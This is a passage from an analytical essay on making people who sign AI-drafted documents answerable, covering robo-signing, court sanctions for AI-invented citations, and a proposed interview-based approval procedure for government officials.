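In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) studied the first year under the rule. Companies made fewer unexplained accounting adjustments that can inflate profits, and were less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Auditors expressed formal reservations about the accounts more often, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees rose significantly. The results were generally similar when Carcello and Li compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, where the rule hadn't changed.

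These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't establish that the signature caused the improvement. The rule took effect around the time of the financial crisis, when any auditor had reason to be careful. The foreign companies help correct for this only if the crisis affected them in the same way. The measures are also ambiguous. A partner might express more reservations because she has checked more or wants to protect herself, and higher fees could pay for extra work or for extra personal risk.

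The United States later chose a milder rule. Since 2017, audit firms there have had to name the lead partner on a public form, but the partner doesn't have to sign the audit report personally. Some early studies of the American rule found better audits, while others found little change. American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits, so publishing their names may have added little. Extra accountability to a researcher seems to have added little for the airline pilots too.

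### The man who signed 400 documents a day

In August 2009 Jeffrey Stephan signed an affidavit, or sworn statement, to help the mortgage company Fannie Mae foreclose on Nicolle Bradbury's house in Maine. He worked for GMAC Mortgage, which handled the loan. In Maine and many other states, a lender could win such a case without a trial if someone with personal knowledge of the loan swore to the facts and nobody disputed them. Stephan's affidavit stated that he had the loan records under his custody and control.

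Bradbury's volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned Stephan under oath ten months later. According to Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan didn't remember signing the affidavit. He signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. In an eight-hour day, that would leave 72 seconds for each, about as long as the housing official has for each statement in hers.

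Stephan checked the borrower's name and the main sums against those on a computer screen. He didn't read every paragraph, look at the attached documents or check that they were all there. His staff then took the affidavit to a notary, who certified that Stephan had sworn to it in person, although he hadn't.

Stephan relied on the lawyers who drafted the affidavits to get them right. The lawyers needed a witness who knew the facts, but Cox (2010) told Congress in *Foreclosed Justice* that they had left the name blank because they didn't know who would sign. Each side could assume that the other had checked. The same thing can happen when an official assumes that an AI system worked from the department's files, and the team that set it up assumes that she will check the draft against those files.

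Some details in Stephan's affidavit were wrong. Levy, dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* in Maine's highest court, notes that the affidavit left out an agreement that had changed the terms of Bradbury's loan. Its account of who owned the mortgage was also hard to reconcile with the agreement's date.

Cox exposed all this by asking Stephan what he read before he signed and whether he looked at the attachments, questions that required no knowledge of mortgage accounting. Similar questions would reveal what almost any truthful signatory had read. ABA Journal's *How 2 pro bono lawyers uncovered robo signer* reports that the discovery helped halt foreclosures in 23 states.

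Questioning hadn't changed how Stephan worked. Lawyers in Florida had asked him about his work in December 2009, and lawyers in New Jersey had done so in early 2010, but in June he still described the same routine as his normal practice. He may have had little choice, with 400 documents arriving every day. According to Levy, a Florida court had penalised GMAC for the same practices in 2006.

The company had little reason to slow down. Cox estimated that at least 94% of Maine homeowners facing foreclosure had no lawyer to oppose it, and that when his network and its partners opposed a request for judgment, judges refused it more than 75% of the time. If both estimates are right and unopposed requests usually succeeded, mortgage companies were losing fewer than one case in twenty on these grounds. Cox was an advocate for the homeowners, and his network may have taken the cases where the mortgage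 companies' claims were weakest, but his estimates would have to be far off for careful reading to be worthwhile to the company.

The penalty in Bradbury's case was small too. The court found that the affidavit was in bad faith and dismissed the claim, leaving Fannie Mae free to bring it again. Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* reports that the state's highest court upheld the decision not to hold GMAC in contempt. Fannie Mae, not Stephan or GMAC, was ordered to pay Bradbury's legal costs, which the Press Herald put at nearly $24,000. That is about 25 cents for each document Stephan signed in a year, at 8,000 a month. Levy argued that the rules on signatures would be a "dead letter" unless courts seriously considered going further. The largest mortgage companies later paid far more in settlements with state and federal authorities.

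The scandal shows that a company can collect sworn signatures for years, and courts can accept them, without anyone checking the signed statements. A single case can't show that earlier questions or larger penalties would have made Stephan read what he signed.

### Readers, questions, delay and cost

The table compares the cases by who reads the signed work or written reasons, whether and how soon questions follow, and what the signatory could lose.

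| Case | Who reads it | Do questions follow? | How soon? | Cost to the signatory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' justifications | Anyone who opens the patient's record | Not routinely | The prompt appears while the doctor is prescribing | A little typing, perhaps embarrassment | Randomised trial |
| Judges in Liu's experiments | The researcher | No | Reasons come before the decision | Almost none | Controlled experiments |
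| BMJ reviewers | Editors and authors, sometimes the public | Rarely | Weeks or months | An author's resentment | Randomised trials |
| British audit partners | Investors and regulators | Mainly if something goes wrong | Often years | Reputation, possibly a career | Before-and-after comparison |
| Stephan | A judge, usually with nobody opposing | Rarely | Ten months in Bradbury's case | None that the court imposed on him | Case history |

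A wide readership doesn't seem to be enough, since reviewers who expected to appear on a public website wrote reports of about the same quality. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because the doctors changed what they did although few people were likely to read their justifications. The doctors and Liu's judges had to give a reason for one particular decision while they could still change their minds, whereas the BMJ reviewers only had to sign a report they were writing anyway. The timing and narrowness of the request may therefore matter more than the size of the audience, though the cases differ in too many other ways to be sure.

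The effect of personal consequences is harder to judge. The audit partners had the most to lose and their work appears to have improved, but theirs is the only apparent success without random assignment. Stephan's case suggests that questions achieve little when a bad answer has no consequences for the signatory and the next 400 documents are waiting.

None of these institutions combined a well-informed reader, questions within days and personal consequences for having no answer. The interview that the housing official might face on Thursday would have all three, so even the best of these trials is only indirect evidence that such an interview would work.

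## Lawyers, judges and officials who already sign AI-drafted text

Lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs already face most of what that interview would involve. They sign in their own names, opposing lawyers are paid to find their mistakes, and a judge can demand an explanation and fine them. Yet courts keep receiving briefs that cite nonexistent cases.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal trial court certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The rule binds people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and many state courts have their own version. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware judge, Will (2026), described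 a lawyer's signature as "not a procedural formality".

A lawyer's filing, like the housing official's policy, takes effect even if the signatory never read it, but a lawyer who signs without reading it has broken the rule.

Good faith is not normally a defence, because the test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this holds when the judge, rather than the opponent, raises the problem. Some allow a penalty in those cases only if there was bad faith or something close to contempt.

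### Five signatures and no checks

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs containing invented quotations and a case that doesn't exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. In his second request, he told it to take the role of a judge and write the order he wanted. The court required all five to explain themselves under penalty of perjury.

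| Lawyer | Checking before signing | Explanation | Penalty besides a public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drafter | None, though he had meant to check | Two relatives were dying, and he was new to ChatGPT | $5,000 and removal from the case |
| The lead lawyer | Never looked at either brief | His firm banned AI, and an outside lawyer had written the faulty parts | $3,000 |
| A senior colleague | Never looked at either brief | The same ban, and he was working on a different filing | $3,000 |
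| The local lawyer | Read both on the day they were due, but looked up no citations | Nothing seemed wrong, and he trusted the drafters | $1,000 |
| A junior lawyer | Corrected typing errors and exhibit numbers in the drafter's work | Nobody expected him to review a lawyer with 30 years' experience | None |

Each of the four who hadn't used ChatGPT could assume that someone else had done the checking, much as the robo-signer and his lawyers did. The court held that none of them could delegate the duty to check. It also pointed out that the two who never looked at the briefs could have avoided the risk simply by not signing.

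The local lawyer's situation most resembles the official's. The lawyer received finished drafts on deadline day, read them through and followed the argument. He had caught a bad citation in an earlier filing because part of it was missing. The invented citations in this brief were complete, so reading it gave him no reason to question them.

The firm's ban on AI may have made matters worse, because two signatories treated it as a reason not to check. The court was unimpressed by a ban without training, enforcement or verification, and ordered the firm to write a better policy.

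The opponent found the errors and listed them in its reply. The judge noticed them only when she read the papers several months later. But opponents don't always check for errors. ABA Journal describes a Minnesota court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked the other side's citations, which turned out to be fictitious.

### What lawyers say when a judge asks

In the Delaware case, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later his opponents reported that it contained invented quotations. The next day he admitted using AI and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. The day after, he insisted the cases supported his arguments and accused the other side of seeking an advantage.

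This looks like defensive bolstering, because he defended the brief when he could have opened the cases it cited. He may just have been in a hurry. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so ignorance is a poor explanation. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

In July the judge ordered the lawyer to say who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether he had read the cited decisions before correcting the brief. These were good questions about process, but the judge asked them more than five months after the error. In November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. Brinsa reports that the court did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

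Lawyers questioned only after filing can also give false answers. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a federal appeals court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements from a lawyer's brief. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges couldn't find the quotations in the free databases she named. She admitted using AI only when the judges asked directly, and they didn't believe her claim that it had just helped to organise her arguments. They fined her $2,500. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

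Judges try to encourage honesty with lighter penalties. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases for Ars Technica and found that many judges called admitting AI use the simplest way to reduce a penalty. The US District Court for the District of Delaware imposed no penalty on a lawyer who disclosed his errors quickly and took full responsibility.

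### The range of penalties

Most of the fines in the Kansas court's survey ranged from $500 to $31,000. An Ontario tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert who spoke to Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

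A $3,000 fine is less than a day's work for a lawyer who charges $400 an hour. The public record of the fine probably hurts more, since clients can find it for years. Neither deters everyone. In *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, Melendez (2026) describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised it wouldn't happen again, and then cited more invented cases.

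Courts also disagree about whether lawyers should make a separate promise about AI. The appeals court in *Fletcher* had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording names a specific act, like the oaths that did best in the tax experiment, but the rule is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

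### What the number of cases can show

The most widely used count is researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases where nobody confirmed the AI use. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

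The most recent figures will probably rise. The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), but subtracting the 2026 quarters from the current total leaves 944 from before this year. If the quarters are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since found more than 200 cases from before 2026, and he is likely to find more from this autumn.

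The fall is more impressive if AI use grew, which it almost certainly did. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings doubled between the first and third quarters while cases fell by 19%, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about 59%. Nobody knows how much these filings actually grew, because AI text is hard to identify. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, but a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

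The errors may also be changing. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but finding a false description of a real case requires reading the decision. The judges in *Fletcher* thought errors were shifting towards the second kind. A falling count could therefore mean either that there are fewer errors or that they are harder to detect.

The count also doesn't measure how well holding professionals answerable works. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers or their firms. Lawyers may check more because they have careers to lose, but the difference could equally reflect how many people without lawyers now use AI. Lee warns against treating the shares as error rates.

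The total is small beside the number of court cases. Vaquill (2026) put the American part of the database at 1,492 in October, and Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) estimates roughly 40 million US case filings since January 2023. That is about one database entry for every 27,000 cases. But many of those cases never involved a legal brief, and the database leaves out every error that no judge wrote about.

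### Judges who withdrew their rulings

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with invented quotations. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order that named the wrong parties and quoted words that weren't in the law at issue. Wingate at first called his mistakes clerical.

In October, Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released letters from both judges that gave fuller explanations. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the documents had gone out before their usual review.

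A judge's signed ruling can change someone's life. If the judge failed to read it, the parties can ask for a correction or appeal, but they can't ask a court to fine the judge. An account of how the drafts were made emerged only after a senator asked about two errors that had already become public.

Wingate's new procedure is more useful than the explanations. A second clerk now reviews each draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The copies should make checking quicker, but the second clerk may add less, since five signatures in Kansas added little scrutiny.

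### Officials and consultants

It is often hard to tell who will answer for a government report that turns out to contain invented sources. In 2025 Deloitte corrected a report on welfare compliance that it had written for the Australian government for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used a generative AI system, and it repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

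That May, the White House had corrected a report on children's health after the news site NOTUS found that it cited nonexistent studies. The press secretary called the errors formatting issues and didn't say whether AI had produced them. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* described invented material in a consultancy's report on AI. In these cases outsiders found the problem, and most of the response came from the organisation.

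The English Court of Appeal criticised a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that his force removed him from frontline duty.

West Midlands Police cited a football match that never took place in its case for keeping Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters out of a game in Birmingham. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force didn't use AI and that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he told them in a letter that Copilot had produced it. The home secretary said she had no confidence in him, and he retired within days. Inspectors had also found that the force looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, so the AI error wasn't the only reason he left.

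Guildford's first answer was wrong because he didn't know how his force had produced the document. An official who has never asked where a figure came from may unintentionally give a committee a false account.

### Cigna's doctors

Signing can become a formality even when the law requires a professional's judgement. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The robo-signer in Maine had sixty times as long for each document. At Cigna, a computer system compared each diagnosis with the tests the company would pay for and grouped the mismatches. Doctors could then sign off a batch without opening the patients' files.

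Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and didn't use AI, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed, however. They could appeal, but in a document about one test Cigna expected only about 5% of them to do so, which means few doctors would have had to explain a particular rejection.

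### Rules that name a person

Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human oversight of government AI can become "procedural theater", where a person is present but can't realistically exercise judgement. The table compares who must answer for what under Rule 11 and three newer rules.

| Rule | Who is named | Who can question them | When | About what |
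|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Everyone who signs | The judge, often prompted by the opponent | Weeks or months after filing | Whether they made a reasonable inquiry |
| Australian government AI policy | An accountable official in each agency, and an owner for each significant use of AI | Mainly the agency's leaders and the Digital Transformation Agency | No fixed time | Whether the agency follows the policy |
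| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The people an organisation assigns to oversee the system | Regulators and affected people, who approach the organisation | Usually after a decision | How it supervises the system, and the system's part in the decision |
| Linux kernel | The person who submits the code | Maintainers, and anyone on the public mailing list | Before the code goes in, and afterwards | What the code does and where it came from |

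Since 2024, Australia has required most federal agencies to appoint accountable officials for AI. The current version of its AI policy took effect in December 2025 and is phasing in owners for particular uses of AI. These officials and owners answer for how an agency manages AI, not for each document it produces. If a department published the wrong cost for a housing policy, its accountable official could explain the approval process but might never have seen the housing policy.

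The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating the person who signs. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight of them to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare decisions, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They would cover some tools that help judges research the law, but probably not a tool that drafts a general housing policy.

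A less noticed part of the Act would cover that policy if an EU government published it. Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A signature can therefore remove a warning that might have made readers more careful, and the exemption sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

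Volunteers and companies together write the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The project's rules forbid AI systems from adding that line. The human who adds it must review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and a separate line names the AI tool.

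The line is mainly about licensing, so it gives little assurance that the code works. Contributors are under pressure to understand the code because experienced programmers then read it in public, ask why it does what it does, and can refuse it if the contributor has no good answer. The project tells people not to submit anything they couldn't defend. Of the four arrangements, only this one routinely has signatories questioned before the work takes effect, while they can still fix it. But it depends on reviewers having time to ask, and AI lets contributors send them far more code.

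## Building an approval procedure that makes signatories answerable

A department that has to publish a housing policy at five o'clock can't put it through public argument first, as the Linux project does with code. But it can warn the official who signs it that someone may question her, change what she signs, and question a few randomly chosen signatories within days. The five steps below are in the order she would meet them. No organisation seems to have tried them together, and most of the evidence for each comes from tasks other than approving documents.

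### Before she opens the draft

At noon, an hour before the draft arrives, the official receives an email. It says that a computer will pick one in ten approvals and refusals at random. If hers is picked, two people from other departments will spend 15 minutes asking how she satisfied herself about particular statements. The email includes sample questions and explains that the interviewers won't ask whether the policy is a good idea.

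Advance notice has the best experimental support of the five steps. People who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than people who found out afterwards. But they had nobody else to answer to, and extra accountability made no significant difference to airline pilots. The email states who will ask questions and what the questions will be about, because recruiters who were told only that questions would follow didn't reliably check more.

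In the second step, the signatory spends fifteen minutes writing her five questions for the draft. The software releases the draft only after she saves the list, so she can't adjust the questions to fit what she finds. Experiments on hiring and on AI-generated plans give this step fair support, though nobody has tested whether officials write good questions for themselves.

### What she signs for

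Most approval pages have a single signature line that covers everything from the cost to the spelling. The third step is to replace that line with a form that lists each part of the document, who answers for it, and what that person did. By five o'clock the official's form looks like this.

| Part of the policy | Who answers for it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The official | Compared the draft with the finance note, learned from finance that £4 million covers only the first year, and changed the total to £14 million |
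| Power to enter homes | The official and a named lawyer | She read the section cited, and the lawyer confirmed that it covers occupied homes |
| Number of inspectors | The official | Compared the figure with last year's recruitment |
| Objections | The official | Read 20 of the 300 consultation responses, chosen at random |
| Help for tenants | Nobody | Marked "to be confirmed", because the housing officer didn't answer the phone |
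| Schemes in other countries | Nobody | Removed |

This has taken her all four hours. She spent 15 minutes on the questions, 23 minutes on each of the five checks, an hour and forty minutes reading the draft, and ten minutes on the form.

The evidence for the form is indirect. In the tax game, promises that named a specific act seemed to work better than appeals to honour. In Kansas, the lawyers who signed the same briefs could each assume that someone else had checked them. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a similar practice in a university course. Students hand in a five-line log of what they predicted, which checks they ran and what happened, and the examiner asks them about it.

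The form can name only people who have agreed to answer questions, so "the AI system" isn't a valid entry. Without this rule, the official could sign for the spelling and name "the team" as responsible for the cost figures. If nobody will answer for a part, the department removes it or tells readers that nobody has checked it.

### The interview

On Thursday morning the computer picks her policy, and the interview, the fourth step, follows an hour later. One interviewer can read a costing and the other knows housing law. She has never worked with either and doesn't know what they think of inspections.

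They have already compared six statements in the policy with their sources, and they ask her about three. She changed the first, the cost, and kept the second, the number of inspectors. The computer picked the third from the rest of the document. They ask what each source said, how she dealt with any difference between the source and the policy, and what she decided not to check. She can bring the policy and her notes, but no AI tool.

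The draw includes refusals because an official could otherwise avoid interviews by never signing anything. Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, propose that universities similarly question perhaps 10% of students at short notice. They hope the notice will make students engage with the material. But an official who has already signed can use the notice only to improve her answers, so an hour to find her notes is enough.

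The theory behind the interview is that people are more self-critical when they face a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. That theory is stronger than the evidence for the interview itself, since no experiment has shown that expecting one leads people to find more errors in an AI draft. The closest practice is in universities.

### Oral examinations of AI-assisted work

Gecker (2026) reports in *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* that American colleges are turning to oral exams because of AI. The University of Sydney's *Oral exams for research units of study in honours degrees* makes an oral exam compulsory for honours students who started in 2026 or later. It recommends that at least two examiners question the student for 10 to 15 minutes, concentrating on how the student did the work. The exam must be held in person, because AI tools can supply convincing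 answers and even imitate a student's face and voice.

These universities have a problem similar to the housing department's. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes business students at New York University who handed in thoughtful analyses. When their teachers questioned them in class, many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work.

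Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, measured this gap on an operating systems course in Israel, where students could use AI to write their programs. An AI examiner asked each of 247 students three questions about specific lines of their own code. In the main analysis, students' scores for their answers barely correlated with the quality of their code (−0.07), but correlated moderately with their average grade across the degree (0.42). So the interview measured something that a reader couldn't see in the code. Part of it may be general ability, or skill at explaining things, which an official could have without having checked the document.

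It is less clear whether expecting an examination changes how people work. Sarne and colleagues compared students who expected the AI examiner with students who expected only automatic tests of their code. The median score was 100 out of 100 in both groups, so the tests could not show a difference.

*Combating Harms of Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University that began to allow AI. Each week, a teaching assistant questioned each of the 96 students for 15 minutes about the code they had submitted. Ninety per cent of students said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better.

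Students pasted in 68% of their code, up from 61% the year before, but spent about as long on assignments. Fowles and colleagues suggest that the students were preparing for the interviews. Scores on supervised exams didn't change significantly. The effect of the interviews is hard to isolate because the course also moved its lectures to video that term and students weren't randomly assigned. The interviews also counted for 70% of each assignment's mark, a stronger incentive than a one-in-ten chance of an interview.

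Understanding a document is also different from checking it. A student who can explain every line of a program may not have noticed that it gives wrong answers. The department's interviewers therefore need to ask about the finance note as well as the draft.

### What counts as a good answer

In the fifth step, the interviewers judge whether the official's reasoning was sensible for someone who had four hours. Experiments don't consistently show that this works better than judging results, but the scheme's results could take years to appear.

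An official gives a good answer if she says, "I didn't check that page, and I said so on the form." She fails if she can't describe a check she claimed to have made, or knows nothing about a part she signed for. The instructor in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* similarly fails students who score too low on verification, whatever their total. Under such a rule, an official who didn't open the finance note can't make up for it by speaking well.

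She also faces no penalty for refusing to sign, provided she says what is missing. If finance hadn't answered the phone, she would have sent the minister's office a paragraph explaining why the policy had to wait until morning. If her manager counted such notes against her, she would probably have signed anyway.

The evidence for this leniency is thin and comes mainly from Fox and Staw's role-play, in which people playing administrators with insecure jobs stuck with a failing policy. Tetlock told Beck that self-criticism can look thoughtful to one observer and like flip-flopping to another. If the interviewers take the second view, officials will learn to bluff. But nobody has tested whether signatories admit more, or check more, when they can safely express doubt.

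Failing needs to carry more than a mild penalty, because a mild one produced no reading at all in the effort model. After a first failure, someone could recheck the whole document, and the official could have a second interview with different questions, as students at Sydney do. After a second failure, she would lose the authority to approve AI drafts until she passed.

### Hours and money

Suppose each interviewer spends 45 minutes preparing, 15 minutes interviewing and 15 minutes writing up the result. Including half an hour of the official's time, each interview takes three hours of work. If 50 officials each decide on 20 policies a year, the department holds 100 interviews, which take 300 hours and cost £18,000 at £60 an hour.

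The reading costs far more. If officials used to spend half an hour on a document before signing and now spend four hours, the department loses 3,500 hours a year, or £210,000. Suppose that one draft in twenty has a serious error and the procedure catches half of the errors that would have got through. The department then pays about £9,000 for each error it catches. That is worth paying to catch a wrong cost in a national policy but not a wrong date in a newsletter, so the department should keep a list of the documents that need the procedure.

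Universities have found that interviews take a lot of staff time because they have to examine every student. Tan reports in *Talk Isn't Cheap* that examining 60 students at Newcastle, with two markers present each time, took 80 hours of staff time. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that scale was the most consistent objection to oral assessment at a workshop on computing courses. A department has no marks to award, so it can interview far fewer people, as long as everyone believes they could be chosen.

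An AI interviewer could question every signatory. Model fees for the system that Sarne and colleagues tested averaged no more than $1.37 per examination. But staff had given students a faulty file, and the system's code grader took marks off the students for it in 148 of 216 reviews. Five students also appealed against their oral scores, and all five won. A department could therefore use an AI system to help interviewers prepare, but people should decide who fails.

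### How people would get round it

Officials will tell each other what the interviewers ask. Folwell (2026), in *Interview assessment as compressed judgement*, spoke to 13 students and four staff on a degree with assessed interviews and found that students prepared material, such as ready-made examples, that assessors would quickly recognise as evidence. An official could similarly prepare one good example, such as a phone call to finance, and use it in every interview.

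The department can reduce this by using ordinary code, rather than a language model, to choose the statements at random. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told a language model to pick one of eight case studies at random, and in one week it picked the same one in six of seven examinations. They fixed this by drawing a random number in code instead. Some questions can safely be public, because an official who knows she may be asked what the finance note said still has to find out what it said.

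Her staff or an AI system could also write her answers. *A Tool-Invariant Framework* concedes that a student can rehearse with AI the night before, but argues that anyone who practises until they can survive follow-up questions has learned the material. This is a good reply for a university, which wants students to learn, but an official could rehearse a perfect explanation of a wrong cost. If a staff member compared the figures for her, the form should name that person, who should also come to the interview.

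The interviewers may go easy on her. If two departments question each other's officials, everyone knows that the roles will be reversed next month. After a year, officials will also know what each interviewer likes to hear. The department could rotate interviewers and include some from outside government, such as a lawyer who acts for landlords. It could also give interviewers a policy with a planted error that the signatory missed, and see whether they notice. Some interviewers will also be stricter than others. A third of the Utah students who said what they disliked complained of this about their assistants.

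Even if everyone is honest, the procedure can fail when there are too many documents to approve. An official who expects to be interviewed about a document still has limited time to read it, so the department has to limit how much she can approve. If a 60-page policy takes four hours, she can approve one in an afternoon. If more arrive, the department can appoint more signatories, publish later or ask for shorter drafts. A 15-page version of the inspection policy would take 25 minutes to read, and probably few landlords or tenants would miss the other 45 pages.

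Finally, the interviews may continue after everyone has stopped taking them seriously. If 100 interviews lead to no failures or corrections, and nobody has refused to sign in a thousand decisions, either the drafts are very good or the interviewers have stopped trying. Planting errors in some drafts would show which is true. The department should publish the numbers of failures, corrections and refusals each year, because otherwise only the people who run the interviews will know them.

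### Blame without control

The form puts the official's name beside a machine's estimate of a scheme's cost. Elish (2019) gives a reason to worry about this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the human nearest an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over it.

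One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been looking away from the road, but she hadn't designed the software or decided that a person should monitor it, a job people do badly.

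The five steps could make this worse. They produce a written record of what the official failed to check, but no record of the manager's decision to buy the AI system and give her one afternoon to check the document. If the cost turns out to be wrong, the manager can point to her form.

The managers who deploy the system should therefore fill in a form too. They would state how often its drafts have contained serious errors, which sources it can access and how many hours signatories get, and they would go into the same random draw. If an official fails an interview because she had three policies to approve that afternoon, the interviewers should record the failure against whoever sent her the policies. Her right to refuse also gives her some of the control that the operators Elish describes lacked.

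Such records may not protect the official from the press, since Elish expects misplaced blame to arise soon after a highly publicised accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but the technicians escaped such blame. They couldn't have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had established the manufacturer's fault before the story became widely known. A form completed before anything goes wrong would at least show quickly what the official could have known.

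### Approval as an excuse for a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that most research shows people can't do what the policies ask. Agencies can then adopt faulty systems because a human is supposedly watching, and blame that human afterwards.

When a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though the system was, by the chief's own account, wrong 96% of the time. A housing department could use the five steps to deflect blame from its AI system in the same way, by answering every complaint about the system with a reply that a named official approves each policy and may face an interview.

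Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. He points out that judging such a prediction can be harder than making one. The cost of the inspection scheme is easier to judge, because the official can compare it with the finance note in minutes. Green's objection applies more directly to the draft's forecast of how landlords will react, because she has no note to check it against. She should sign for the forecast only as an opinion, and say whose opinion it is.

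Green's remedy also fits the procedure. He wants agencies to publicly justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. By that standard, the department couldn't call the official's signature a safeguard until it had measured what share of errors signatories catch. It should also tell readers the result, even if it is as low as 30%.

He also warns that effective oversight can make a system look respectable even when nobody should use it. The five steps don't help a department decide whether AI should draft housing policy, so it has to settle that question before it designs a form.

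### Stress, defensiveness and delay

Interviews make people nervous. In a survey of New York students, 83% of respondents in the first group found their AI-run oral examination more stressful than a written one, compared with 63% in the next group. By then the system asked several questions at once less often and no longer used an imitation of a professor's voice that students had called aggressive. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research in which stress fell after students' first oral examination, so an official's first interview could be a practice one that leaves no record.

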